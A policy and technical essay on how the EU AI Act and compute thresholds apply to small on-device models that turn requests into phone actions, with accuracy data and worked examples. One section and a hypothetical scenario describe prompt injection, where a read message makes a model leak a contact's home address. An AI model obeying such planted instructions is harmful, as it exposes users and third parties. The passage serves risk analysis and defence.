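# Regulating small on-device AI models that act inside phones, browsers and apps

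## Models, products and the places where a legal duty can attach

A small on-device AI model is a language model compact enough to run on a person's own phone or computer, without a company's server. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Small models can have millions of parameters or fewer, and large ones more than 400 billion, according to *AI could become “lighter” and run on commonly held devices*, a 2025 brief from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre. The models discussed here have fewer than one billion parameters.

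Some small on-device models now take actions as well as write text. Google's *FunctionGemma*, a model with 270 million parameters, turns a request such as "Turn on the flashlight" into a function call, a structured output that names a software function and its arguments. Other software then executes the call. Google DeepMind's product page presents privacy as one selling point, because the phone processes the data itself. Local processing also means that the request need not pass through the developer's server.

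Laws and bills on AI often use training compute to decide which models need rules. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of computer arithmetic, used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use this measure because it combines model size and data size in one number. It is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a model with 270 million parameters takes about 27 percent of the compute of a model with one billion trained on the same data. The Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP corresponds roughly to a billion parameters and a large amount of data. Most smaller models fall below it, but a small model can cross it if its developer trains it on enough data.

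The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Policy Horizons Canada warns that rules aimed only at large models may not be effective. It cites Phi-3, a model released in 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters, which performed comparably to GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion. Phi-3 is itself above the small range.

### From model to product

A model cannot do anything on a phone by itself. It consists of parameters and an architecture, which sets out the calculations that use those parameters. Before anyone can use it, somebody has to add a screen or a microphone, a list of functions the model may call, and code that executes the calls. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, distinguishes models from AI systems. Recital 97, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, treats models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems themselves,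 because they need further components such as a user interface. An AI system is the working product. The Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers machine-based systems that have some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments".

A deployment is the use of such a system in a particular setting. If the same assistant runs on a teenager's phone and a recruiter's laptop, there is one model and one system but two deployments.

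The boundary between model and system is less settled than the Act's structure suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) counts 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, but only 43 of "AI model", many of which define a model only by its place in a system. The paper proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. Under those definitions, the parameters that a company changes by further training are part of the model, while the list of permitted functions and the "Send this email?" prompt are part of the system.

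Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish models from the products built on them. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues recount, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to the developer of the system rather than to the underlying model, because components of the system had elicited the output. But an order against a product can leave the model inside it unchanged. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, although the disputed data may by then have been embedded in the model.

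### Who is who in one product

This section uses an invented product, the example assistant, to distinguish the roles. Google trains and publishes FunctionGemma. A small software company fine-tunes the model, training it further on the company's own examples, and builds it into a phone assistant. The assistant can do the seven things listed in Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions*: turn the flashlight on, turn it off, create a contact, send an email, show a place on the map, open the Wi-Fi settings and add a calendar event. An app store offers the assistant for download, and someone installs it.

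| Who | Part played | Title under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Trained and published the original model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, if the model qualifies as one |
| The software company | Fine-tuned the model; built the app and put its name on it | Provider of an AI system |
| The app store | Offers the app for download | Possibly distributor |
| The phone's owner | Uses the app | Deployer, if the use is professional |

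A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different systems. A provider develops a GPAI model or an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The software company is also an "integrator", the everyday word for a company that builds another company's model into its own product. The Act's nearest term, "downstream provider", is wider because it also covers companies that build in their own models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change any of these definitions.

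The first row of the table is conditional because the Act defines "provider" only for AI systems and GPAI models. It has no term for the developer of a model that is not general-purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) observes that GPAI models are the only models the Act regulates as models.

One company can hold several of these roles. Google trained FunctionGemma, built the AI Edge Gallery app that runs its demonstration of the model, and distributes the app through Google Play. Google also offers the app on iOS, where Apple owns the store.

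### Four places for a duty

A legislature could regulate the example assistant by attaching a duty to the model, the finished product as used, the company, or the distribution channel. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares the first three.

A model-based duty depends on a property of the model, usually its training compute, and falls on the developer. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed this kind of duty on developers of the very largest models. There is a good case for regulating the developer when the fault is in the model's parameters. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give the example of a model that can reproduce sensitive training data. Its developer can limit this more reliably than many app makers adding overlapping safeguards. But they also point out that the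 developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone else chooses the tools and the setting. Google, for example, does not know whether the software company will connect FunctionGemma to a flashlight or to an email account.

A duty on the finished product does not depend on the size of the model. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's regulatory profile depends on the domain it works in, the kind of external action it takes, and whose rights that action affects. Architecture is little help to a regulator, because the great majority of agents share the same pattern of a language model calling tools. In their classification, an agent that answers customers' questions is mainly subject to transparency duties, while one that screens job applications is a high-risk system, the category with the Act's heaviest product requirements, even though both could run on the same model. Ball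 and Ramakrishnan object that use-based rules can be just as burdensome as model-based ones, and often more so, and that they still hurt developers by making customers reluctant to adopt the technology.

They prefer rules that attach to the company, triggered for instance by its yearly spending on AI research and development. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level. The proposal concerns only the few firms that build the most advanced systems, and it expressly leaves aside narrow, single-task systems. In the case of the example assistant, it would probably cover Google, for reasons unrelated to FunctionGemma, but not the software company. The proposal therefore cannot be applied unchanged to small models, though this is not a flaw, since it was written to address frontier risks.

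App stores are an attractive place to attach a duty because many apps pass through a few of them. A store might fit the AI Act's definition of a distributor, which is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. But a store may distribute only part of the product. In Google's demonstration, the developer installs the Gallery app from Google Play and then loads a fine-tuned model into it from Google Drive. A check at the store would cover the app but miss the model that acts on the phone.

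### What "regulate the deployment" can mean

People who find compute thresholds a poor fit for small models often propose regulating deployment instead. That leaves unclear who would have the legal duty, because "deploy" has more than one meaning. In Google's developer guide, deploying a model means loading it onto a device, so the deployer is the developer, whereas under the AI Act the deployer is the user.

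To reduce the risk of the example assistant sending an email to the wrong person, a duty on the software company could require a confirmation screen before anything leaves the phone, and a duty on the app store could bar the app until it has one. A duty on the deployer could require some users to check recipients. It would bind a letting agent writing to tenants, but not the same person writing to a sister. The AI Act covers several of these parties, including providers, deployers, importers, distributors and product manufacturers.

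The choice of where to place a legal duty should depend heavily on who can change the product. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience of software providers shifting risk management onto end users, and warn that this undermines risk management where the people responsible lack practical control. The owner of a phone can refuse a permission or delete the app, but can rarely retrain the model or rewrite the list of functions.

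A deployment-based duty is best understood as one triggered by what a product does, where and for whom, regardless of the size of its model. A law must also name the person who has to perform the duty.

### Agents without a category of their own

An agent is an AI system that takes input from its environment and carries out actions that affect that environment. The AI Act does not use the word as a legal category. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a published answer to a common question, the European Commission acknowledges this and says the existing definitions are sufficient. It gives function calls as an example of an agent's actions, which makes the answer directly relevant to the example assistant. According to the Commission, an agent will "typically" contain at least a GPAI model, and it counts as an AI system because it will usually have some form of interface.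 The Commission says it can hardly be more precise because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of things, and it calls its views "only preliminary".

Gardhouse and colleagues quote the Commission's sentence without the qualifier. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, similarly described agents in April 2026 as covered "mainly" through the rules on general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). A general-purpose AI system is, by definition, built on a GPAI model. If FunctionGemma is too narrow to be a GPAI model, and it is the only model in the example assistant, Virkkunen's description does not fit that assistant.

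The assistant would still be an AI system under the Act. Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element of the Act's definition, and an app with a screen, a microphone and access to the user's email clearly fits it. MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that Virkkunen's remarks prompted questions about whether agents always qualify. But the Act's prohibitions, transparency rules and high-risk requirements all address AI systems, so they can apply even where there is no GPAI model.

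According to the European Commission's general answers on GPAI models, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. The last duty is the most useful to an integrator. If the model is not a GPAI model, these duties do not apply, and the software company is not entitled to that explanation. The company must still meet its own duties, using whatever Google chooses to publish or what it can learn by testing.

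The loss is smaller than it appears, because providers who release a GPAI model under a genuinely free and open-source licence are already exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act also partly substitutes for those duties by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But the amended text in the European Union's Omnibus exempts suppliers who offer components other than GPAI models to the public under a free and open-source licence. Neither the documentation duties nor the written-agreement requirement therefore covers a small, narrow, openly licensed model.

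A product built on a small model can still involve a GPAI model in two ways. First, the small model may itself be one, because the European Commission says the compute threshold is "not an absolute rule", and a model below it still qualifies if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. Second, the product may also use a larger model. Google offers FunctionGemma for this kind of setup, in which it handles common commands on the phone and passes harder ones to a model such as the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. If the software company adds that option in an update, its product will probably rely on a GPAI model where the earlier version did not, even though the flashlight and email functions work as before.

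The word "unregulated" is therefore ambiguous, because a model can fall outside the rules for GPAI models while the product around it stays inside the AI Act. The product can also fall outside the Act's listed risk categories. The European Commission states that such systems face no requirements under the Act, which is slightly too strong, since the Act asks providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's AI literacy. The Commission cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that put these systems at 85 percent of all AI systems. A product outside the listed categories is still subject to other law, including data protection, product security and product liability, each of which applies under its own conditions. For the example assistant, the question is which of these duties apply when the model-level ones do not, and whether they fall on someone who can change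 what the assistant does.

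## How a small model turns a request into an action, and how it fails

Google's Mobile Actions demo, which connects FunctionGemma to the seven functions listed earlier, shows each step of a function call, from the user's request to the phone's response.

### From words to a function call

Suppose a user says "Show me the San Francisco airport on map", one of Google's example commands. FunctionGemma accepts only text, so speech-recognition software has to transcribe the words first. The app then assembles the model's input: an instruction to call functions, the definitions of the available functions, the current date and time, and the user's request. The model needs the date to turn a word like "tomorrow" into a calendar entry.

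A function definition is short. In Google's guide, the one for maps has a name (`show_map`), a one-sentence description and one required argument, a text string called `query` that can hold a place name, a business or an address. Everything else the model needs to know to use the function has to come from its training.

The model then generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Here the output should amount to `show_map(query="San Francisco airport")`, with a marker on either side so the app can find the call. The phone has not acted on the call yet. Google's model card, which the AI company Unsloth reprints on its page *functiongemma-270m-it*, describes the output as calls for the developer to make on the model's behalf.

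The app's own software then extracts the function name and the arguments. A careful app checks them against the definition to make sure that the function exists, every required argument is present, and each argument has the right type, such as a number where the function expects one. If the call passes, the app executes it, for example by asking the phone's map app to open at that location. This check catches a missing location but not a wrong one, so "San Diego airport" would pass even if the user had asked for somewhere else.

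The user does not always get a chance to stop the action. A permission usually covers a whole class of actions, so someone who has allowed an app to read the address book does not see a new prompt for each contact. A confirmation screen covers a single action, such as sending a particular email to a particular address, and appears only if the developer or the operating system has provided one. Developers can also choose functions that leave the final step to the user. One of Google's seven functions opens the Wi-Fi settings but lets the user change them. An email function can either open a draft or send the message.

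After the app executes the call, it can feed the result back into the model for a second pass, in which the model writes a sentence telling the user what happened. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) built an Android app around their own version of the model and ran it on a Pixel 8 Pro. A typical turn took about 13 seconds, with nine spent on the first pass, two on the function and two on the reply. Google reports much faster performance on a Samsung S25 Ultra, where the first token of output appeared after 0.3 seconds.

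One request can need several calls. In Tiny Garden, a game Google built on the same model, the command "Plant sunflowers in the top row and water them" becomes separate planting and watering calls, each with grid positions. If the first call is right and the second is wrong, the app will already have carried out the first when the error appears, unless it checks all the calls before running any.

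FunctionGemma can also act as what Google calls a "traffic controller", passing harder requests to a bigger model. This adds a decision that can go wrong. If the small model keeps a request that is too hard for it, the phone may carry out a bad function call. If it passes on a request it could have handled, and the bigger model runs on a server, personal information leaves the phone unnecessarily, which defeats one of the main purposes of local processing.

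### What 85 percent accuracy means

Google reports that fine-tuning FunctionGemma on the Mobile Actions dataset raised its accuracy from 58 to 85 percent on examples not used in training. Google DeepMind's product page describes this as a 47 percent improvement, because the 27-point gain is 47 percent of the original 58.

If every command had an independent 85 percent chance of success, a person who gave 20 commands would see three fail on average. The chance that all 20 succeeded would be 0.85^20, or about 4 percent.

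Rezagholizadeh and Samiee repeated the test on 961 examples and counted an answer as correct only if every function name and argument matched. The original model scored 58.8 percent, almost exactly Google's figure, but Google's public fine-tuned version scored 90.3 percent. Because the original model's two scores nearly match, the higher score probably reflects a better version of the fine-tuned model rather than a more lenient test. At 90.3 percent, the same person would see about two failures in 20 commands and have a 13 percent chance of seeing none.

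The assumption of independence is unrealistic, though, because people repeat the same few commands and a model's errors tend to cluster in certain commands. Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, found an extreme case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At one setting, it got all 20 email prompts and all 20 calculations right but failed all 20 weather requests. A product that averages 85 percent could therefore work perfectly for one owner and always fail at another owner's favourite command.

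The score also gives every error the same weight, so a wrong map location counts as much as an email to the wrong person. Google's seven functions leave out much of what people ask a phone to do, including making calls, sending text messages and opening apps.

Rezagholizadeh and Samiee built a second test to cover these, with 965 examples and fifteen functions, including phone calls, text messages, screenshots and screen brightness. Google's fine-tuned model scored 17.2 percent on it, below the 29.3 percent scored by the model without the extra training. The fine-tuned model named the right functions in only 35 percent of cases, although they were in the list it received. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee suggest that fine-tuning on seven functions had led the model to call those seven, such as opening the Wi-Fi settings, when another function was right. A high score on one list of functions is therefore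 poor evidence of how well a product with a different list will work.

Their fine-tuned version named the right function every time and scored 76.5 percent overall. The remaining errors were in optional yes-or-no arguments, and the score rose to 100 percent when they stopped counting these errors. One such argument determines whether the phone opens the dial pad or places the call directly, and their app fills in "false" if the model leaves it out. Excusing the omission is reasonable when the user wanted "false", but then the right result comes from the app's default rather than the model. The same larger model wrote both the training and test examples, nobody executed the calls, and real users will phrase their requests less neatly than the test examples do.

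A model trained on both sets of functions still scored 76.5 percent on the new ones, but it scored 82.3 percent on Google's seven, eight points below the model trained only on those seven. A company that trains its model to do something new in a software update may therefore make it worse at what it already did.

### Malformed calls and wrong calls

A failed function call is not necessarily dangerous. If the output is too garbled for the app to read, usually nothing happens and the user tries again. If the call is valid but wrong, however, the app executes it.

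Shahriar and Mastoi measured both kinds of failure in five models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, which they had not fine-tuned for the task. Each of the 100 prompts named the right tool and supplied every value, so the model only had to copy them into a standard data format called JSON. They ran each model twice, once always choosing the most probable next token and once with some randomness in the choice. The only model below a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, succeeded on 72 prompts without randomness and 32 with it. Three of the four larger models never succeeded on more than 7. Size alone evidently does not determine reliability at this scale, though the comparison is rough because only some of the models had been trained for conversation.

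Around nine in ten failures happened because the software could not find any readable JSON in the output, even after discarding surrounding text and formatting. Without that step, only 5 of the 1,000 responses would have been readable. Most of these failures would have been irritating but harmless on a phone.

The remaining failures are more worrying because an app may not detect them. With randomness switched on, Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 54 readable calls, of which 22 were wrong: 12 named the wrong tool, seven lacked an argument and three contained a wrong value. An app can detect a missing argument but not a wrong value of the right type, and it can detect a wrong tool only if the name is not on its list or the arguments do not fit. Switching on randomness also cut the model's success rate on email from 95 percent to 25 percent. Whoever builds the product controls this setting, and can therefore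 make the model much less reliable without changing the model itself.

*Less Is More* (2026) describes similar problems from the developer's side. It studies small models (up to about three billion parameters) in a mobile word game, where they only had to write short hints about known words. Given a prompt that works on a large cloud model, a small model may stop halfway through its output, translate the JSON labels into the player's language, or return valid JSON with the wrong content.

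*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, is more optimistic. It argues that accurate arguments and strict adherence to a function's definition matter more than a model's number of parameters. It concludes that small models frequently match or beat larger ones at function calling when developers supply explicit definitions and good checking software. The perfect score for function names in Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's test supports this, at least for a fixed list of functions and tidy requests.

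Developers can force a model's output to follow the required format. This would remove most of the errors that Shahriar and Mastoi counted, but those are the errors that matter least, and the content could still be wrong. A model that would otherwise have produced gibberish might instead produce a valid call to the wrong function, which the app would execute. Shahriar and Mastoi also recommend giving the app only the permissions it needs and having it refer consequential actions to a person.

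Small models have particular difficulty choosing among similar functions. Google's *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* describes a workplace assistant with two search functions, one for internal documents and one for the public web. A question about the reimbursement limit for travel meals should go to the internal search. If the model picks the web search instead, the call is still valid and the search runs, so an employee's question about company policy goes to an outside service.

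A model must also recognize when not to call any function. Google's model card reports FunctionGemma's results on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public set of tests, before any fine-tuning for a particular product. When no available function suited the request, the model correctly made no call in 73.7 percent of cases, so it made an unwanted call about one time in four. It scored 61.6 percent on the simplest requests, 39 percent on those that needed several calls, and 29.5 percent when it also had to choose among several functions. On simple requests contributed by real users, it scored 36.2 percent.

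Much larger models have a milder form of the same weakness. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, the best models are fairly good at choosing a function for a single request. They do considerably worse when a task takes several turns or when they must decide whether to call a function at all.

### Hidden instructions and compressed models

An outsider can also cause a wrong call deliberately by placing instructions in something the model will read, such as a message or a web page. Researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the user's request and the outsider's text both reach the model as tokens, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should ignore.

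The Mobile Actions demo is not very exposed to this, because its model receives little besides the user's words and the developer's list of functions. The exposure grows when a developer adds a function that reads messages or searches the web. The app then feeds the result, including any instructions in it, back into the model for the second pass. If the model can make further calls at that stage, text written by a stranger can trigger one.

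Ordinary accuracy tests cannot show how often a model of this size would follow such instructions. Shahriar and Mastoi excluded adversarial prompts from their benchmark. Google tested FunctionGemma for safety, but the tests used only English prompts and covered only child safety, harmful content, and bias and inaccuracy. These are sensible tests of the text a model produces, but they would not reveal whether an adversarial prompt could make it send an email.

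Compression raises a separate problem, because the model on the phone often differs slightly from the one that was tested. Developers usually store each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. FunctionGemma would occupy about 540 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter and should need about 270 at eight. The compressed file that Rezagholizadeh and Samiee put on a phone was close to that, at 286 megabytes. They state that all their accuracy figures come from the uncompressed version.

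Developers can reduce the loss of quality by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model adapts to it. *Gemma 4 QAT models* (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026) describes versions of Google's larger Gemma 4 models that use this method to save memory and run better on devices. Apple also uses the method. However, a compressed model that performs well may still have lost some of the effects of its safety training. Its tendency to refuse requests depends on the same parameters as its other abilities, and rounding could weaken that tendency while hardly affecting tests of the other abilities. It is therefore sensible to repeat the safety tests on the compressed file.

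Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody intended. Google's fine-tuned model, for example, lost 12 points on functions outside its training. An integrator who fine-tunes a model and then compresses it has changed it twice since the original developer's safety tests.

### What ships on phones and in browsers

The most widely used on-device models are larger than FunctionGemma, and many of their features write or classify text without acting on it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Gemini Nano, the model Google builds into Android, runs on more than 140 million devices, where it suggests replies and summarises audio recordings.

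Gemini Nano 4, the newest version, can do more than earlier ones. It derives from two open models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, named for their roughly two and four billion "effective" parameters (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*). Google promised to add function calling for developers during the preview. *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model powers features such as task automation on Samsung's phones. In August 2026, Li counted only three Samsung and four Pixel models that had Nano 4 (2026, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*).

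Chrome downloads its own copy of Gemini Nano when a website or feature first needs it. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) mentions variants with two and four billion parameters, chosen to suit the computer. The model summarises and proofreads text and helps detect scams. A false alarm from a scam detector can steer someone away from a legitimate business, even though the detector takes no action itself.

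Apple announced two on-device models in 2026, one with three billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The second uses only one to four billion at a time and keeps the rest in the device's storage until a request needs them. Apple assigns "agentic tool use" to a larger model on its servers, which suggests that it does not yet trust the on-device models with the hardest actions. Still, the on-device models do more than write. Apple says it fine-tuned the earlier generation for purposes that include "taking in-app actions", and since 2025 it has also given app developers direct access to the on-device model.

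| Model | Parameters | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| FunctionGemma | 270 million | Calls functions in Google's demo and in developers' own apps |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494 million | Open model for developers; writes text and can produce function calls |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Variants such as 2 and 4 billion | Summarises, proofreads, helps detect scams |
| Gemini Nano 4 on Android | About 2 or 4 billion effective | Writes text, interprets images and audio, powers task automation |
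| Apple AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Processes text and images |
| Apple AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Expressive voices and dictation |

Only the first two rows list small models in the sense used here. Both are mainly for developers and reach far fewer people than Gemini Nano. In July 2026 Google showed FunctionGemma running on the Pixel 10's AI chip and controlling Wi-Fi and maps. The demonstration is evidence that the technology works on a current phone, but not that many people rely on it. For now, small models that can act are easily available components more than mass-market products. To build such a product, a company would need little beyond the model, a dataset and Google's published instructions.

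### Apple's false news summaries

The best-known failure of an AI feature built into phones came from summarizing text, not from a function call. In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that condensed several notifications into one line. That December, it produced a summary under the BBC's name stating that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported it. Another summary, under the name of the *New York Times*, had the false news that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest.

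After the BBC complained, Apple suspended notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 and began italicizing the rest so that people could tell them apart from ordinary notifications.

This case is not evidence about tiny models, though people sometimes cite it as such. Apple says it fine-tuned its foundation models for several tasks, including summarising notifications. At the time, it had an on-device model of about three billion parameters and a larger one on its servers. The on-device model is more likely to have written the summaries, since notifications are private and arrive all day, but Apple does not say which model it used in its general description. Both have well over a billion parameters.

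The case is still useful for judging small models because much of the harm came from the product's design. The false sentence appeared on a locked screen beside a trusted organisation's logo, and many readers would have had no reason to open the article. Apple could address that without retraining the model, by switching the feature off for one category of app and changing the typeface for the others.

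### Deliberate misuse is a separate problem

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that rules based on computing power fail to cover dangerous models. Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, defines "low-compute" models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the category includes models more than a hundred times the size of FunctionGemma.

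For the paper, Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open language models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen sharply, in one case by a factor of about ten in a year. He then estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and fake images, basing their scale on real cases. Most could run on hardware that anyone can buy. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for all of them.

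Puri acknowledges that this second calculation shows only that an attacker could afford to run the models, not that the models are good enough for the attack to succeed. He cites experiments in which people struggled to recognise synthetic faces and voices, and one in which a seven-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The language models in these experiments all have far more than a billion parameters. Some of the image and voice generators are smaller, but they are different kinds of model.

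Puri's most useful finding for regulation is that lowering the compute thresholds would not solve the problem. The ordinary academic and business projects he measured, such as predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than any of the attacks, so a limit low enough to stop the attacks would stop those projects first. He prefers testing what models can do, developing defensive AI, filtering and labeling model outputs, and making institutions more resilient, though he sees difficulties with each.

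We learn little from this about faulty phone assistants. Puri's attacker wants the harm, chooses the model, and can remove any safeguards from a private copy, so a confirmation screen or an app-store rule would not stop them. Both would help the owner of a faulty assistant, who does not want the harm. The two arguments should therefore stay separate, because evidence that criminals can use a 20-billion-parameter model does not show that a 270-million-parameter assistant needs regulating, and making the assistant safe does not stop the criminals.

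### Why a weak model can still do harm

Models this small are too weak to pose some risks. A model that makes mistakes copying an email address into a form is not going to plan a cyberattack. Many of its failures also produce no action at all, which offers some protection.

The risk of accidents, by contrast, is higher with a weaker model because it makes more mistakes. How much harm those mistakes cause depends on what the model may do without asking, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many devices run the same software. The same model can do much more harm with access to a bank account than with access only to the flashlight, where it can do little worse than drain the battery.

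Even a low rate of serious errors can cause many accidents when an assistant is widely used. Suppose one million people each give an assistant ten commands a day, and it matches the 90.3 percent accuracy of Google's fine-tuned model. It would produce about 970,000 incorrect outputs a day. If one in a thousand of those led to something irreversible, there would be 970 such cases a day. The one in a thousand is an assumption. With the same model, the rate could be far lower if the developer required confirmation for risky actions, or higher if the developer was careless.

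The evidence suggests that a low parameter count is not by itself a reason to expect little harm from a product that takes actions. It does not show that small models are more dangerous than large ones. A capable model can also cause serious accidents, and users may give it wider permissions because it usually works.

### Three failures of the example assistant

The example assistant in the previous section could not do much harm with its seven functions. Suppose the software company adds three more in an update, so that the assistant can also delete photos, send payments through a connected account, and share a contact's details. It still uses the fine-tuned 270-million-parameter model and does not ask for confirmation.

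In the first failure, a user asks the assistant to delete the screenshots from last Saturday. The model produces a call that covers the whole week and includes all photos, not just screenshots. Both dates are valid, so the app accepts the call and deletes 200 photos. If the phone keeps deleted photos in a bin for a month, the user can restore them only if they notice within that month.

The second failure costs the user money. The user says "Send Sam fifteen pounds", but there are two Sams in the address book, and the model's call names the wrong one and gives the amount as 50. The call is still valid because the function takes a name and a number. The speech-recognition software may have caused the wrong amount by transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty". A screen showing the recipient's full name and the amount would give the user a good chance of catching the mistake, if they read it. Once the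 money has gone, getting it back may depend on the bank and the recipient's goodwill.

In the third case, the user asks the assistant to read out a new message. The message contains an instruction aimed at the model, and during the second pass the model responds with a call that sends a contact's phone number and home address to the message's sender. The contact, Anna, has never installed the assistant. Better training might make the model less likely to follow the instruction, but the software company could prevent the leak more reliably by blocking the sharing function whenever the model has just read text from outside the phone.

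## How compute thresholds are counted and which small models fall below them

All three failures came from the functions the software company had connected and the checks it had left out. Rules for AI models, however, usually start from the number of operations used in training. The EU uses thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26. The model inside the example assistant is below all of these thresholds, but at least one model with fewer than a billion parameters reaches the lowest one.

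### The EU's two thresholds

The lower threshold helps decide whether a model is a GPAI model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language special weight because a model that handles it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. It counts code as text, so a model of any size that writes function calls meets the second condition.

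The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a GPAI model above this threshold matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The provider can contest this, but it must supply the evidence and cannot rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

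| Training compute | Usual classification | What the model's provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a GPAI model | Nothing under the rules for models |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | GPAI model | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | GPAI model with systemic risk | All of the above, and also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |

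These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Nothing in the table normally applies to a model below the lower threshold. Crossing that threshold may add little burden for the developer of a small open model, because an open licence removes the documentation duties and the need for an EU representative, leaving only the copyright policy and the training summary. The European Commission would not accept a licence as open if it bars commercial use or requires a separate licence once a product has more than a certain number of users.

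### Counting the operations

For language models of the usual design, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

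FunctionGemma is Google's specialised version of an earlier model, Gemma 3 270M. Google's announcement of FunctionGemma gives no token count, but TestingCatalog's *Google rolls out Gemma 3 270M multimodal model for phones* puts the earlier model's training data at six trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × 270 million × 6 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about a tenth of the lower threshold. The figure leaves out the extra training that taught the model to call functions, but a model of this size would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10^23, so an exact count would not change the conclusion. Six trillion looks high, if anything, because Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* gives two trillion tokens for the one-billion-parameter version and 14 trillion for the 27-billion-parameter version.

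The European Commission's own examples include a small model that does cross the threshold. It calls this one Model C, a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

6 × 600 million × 36 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Model C has slightly more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 270M but used about 13 times the compute, mostly because it processed six times as many tokens. The Commission used Model C as one of eight examples to justify where it had set the threshold.

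| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^23 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | 6 trillion (reported) | 9.7 × 10^21 | No |
| Model C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Model E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Model F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |

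Model A is the largest model in the table but falls below the threshold. The Commission does not name its examples, but Model A has the same number of parameters as Phi-3, which Policy Horizons Canada compared with GPT-3.5. If Model A is Phi-3, the GPAI rules presumptively exclude a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT but cover another that is less than a sixth of Model A's size.

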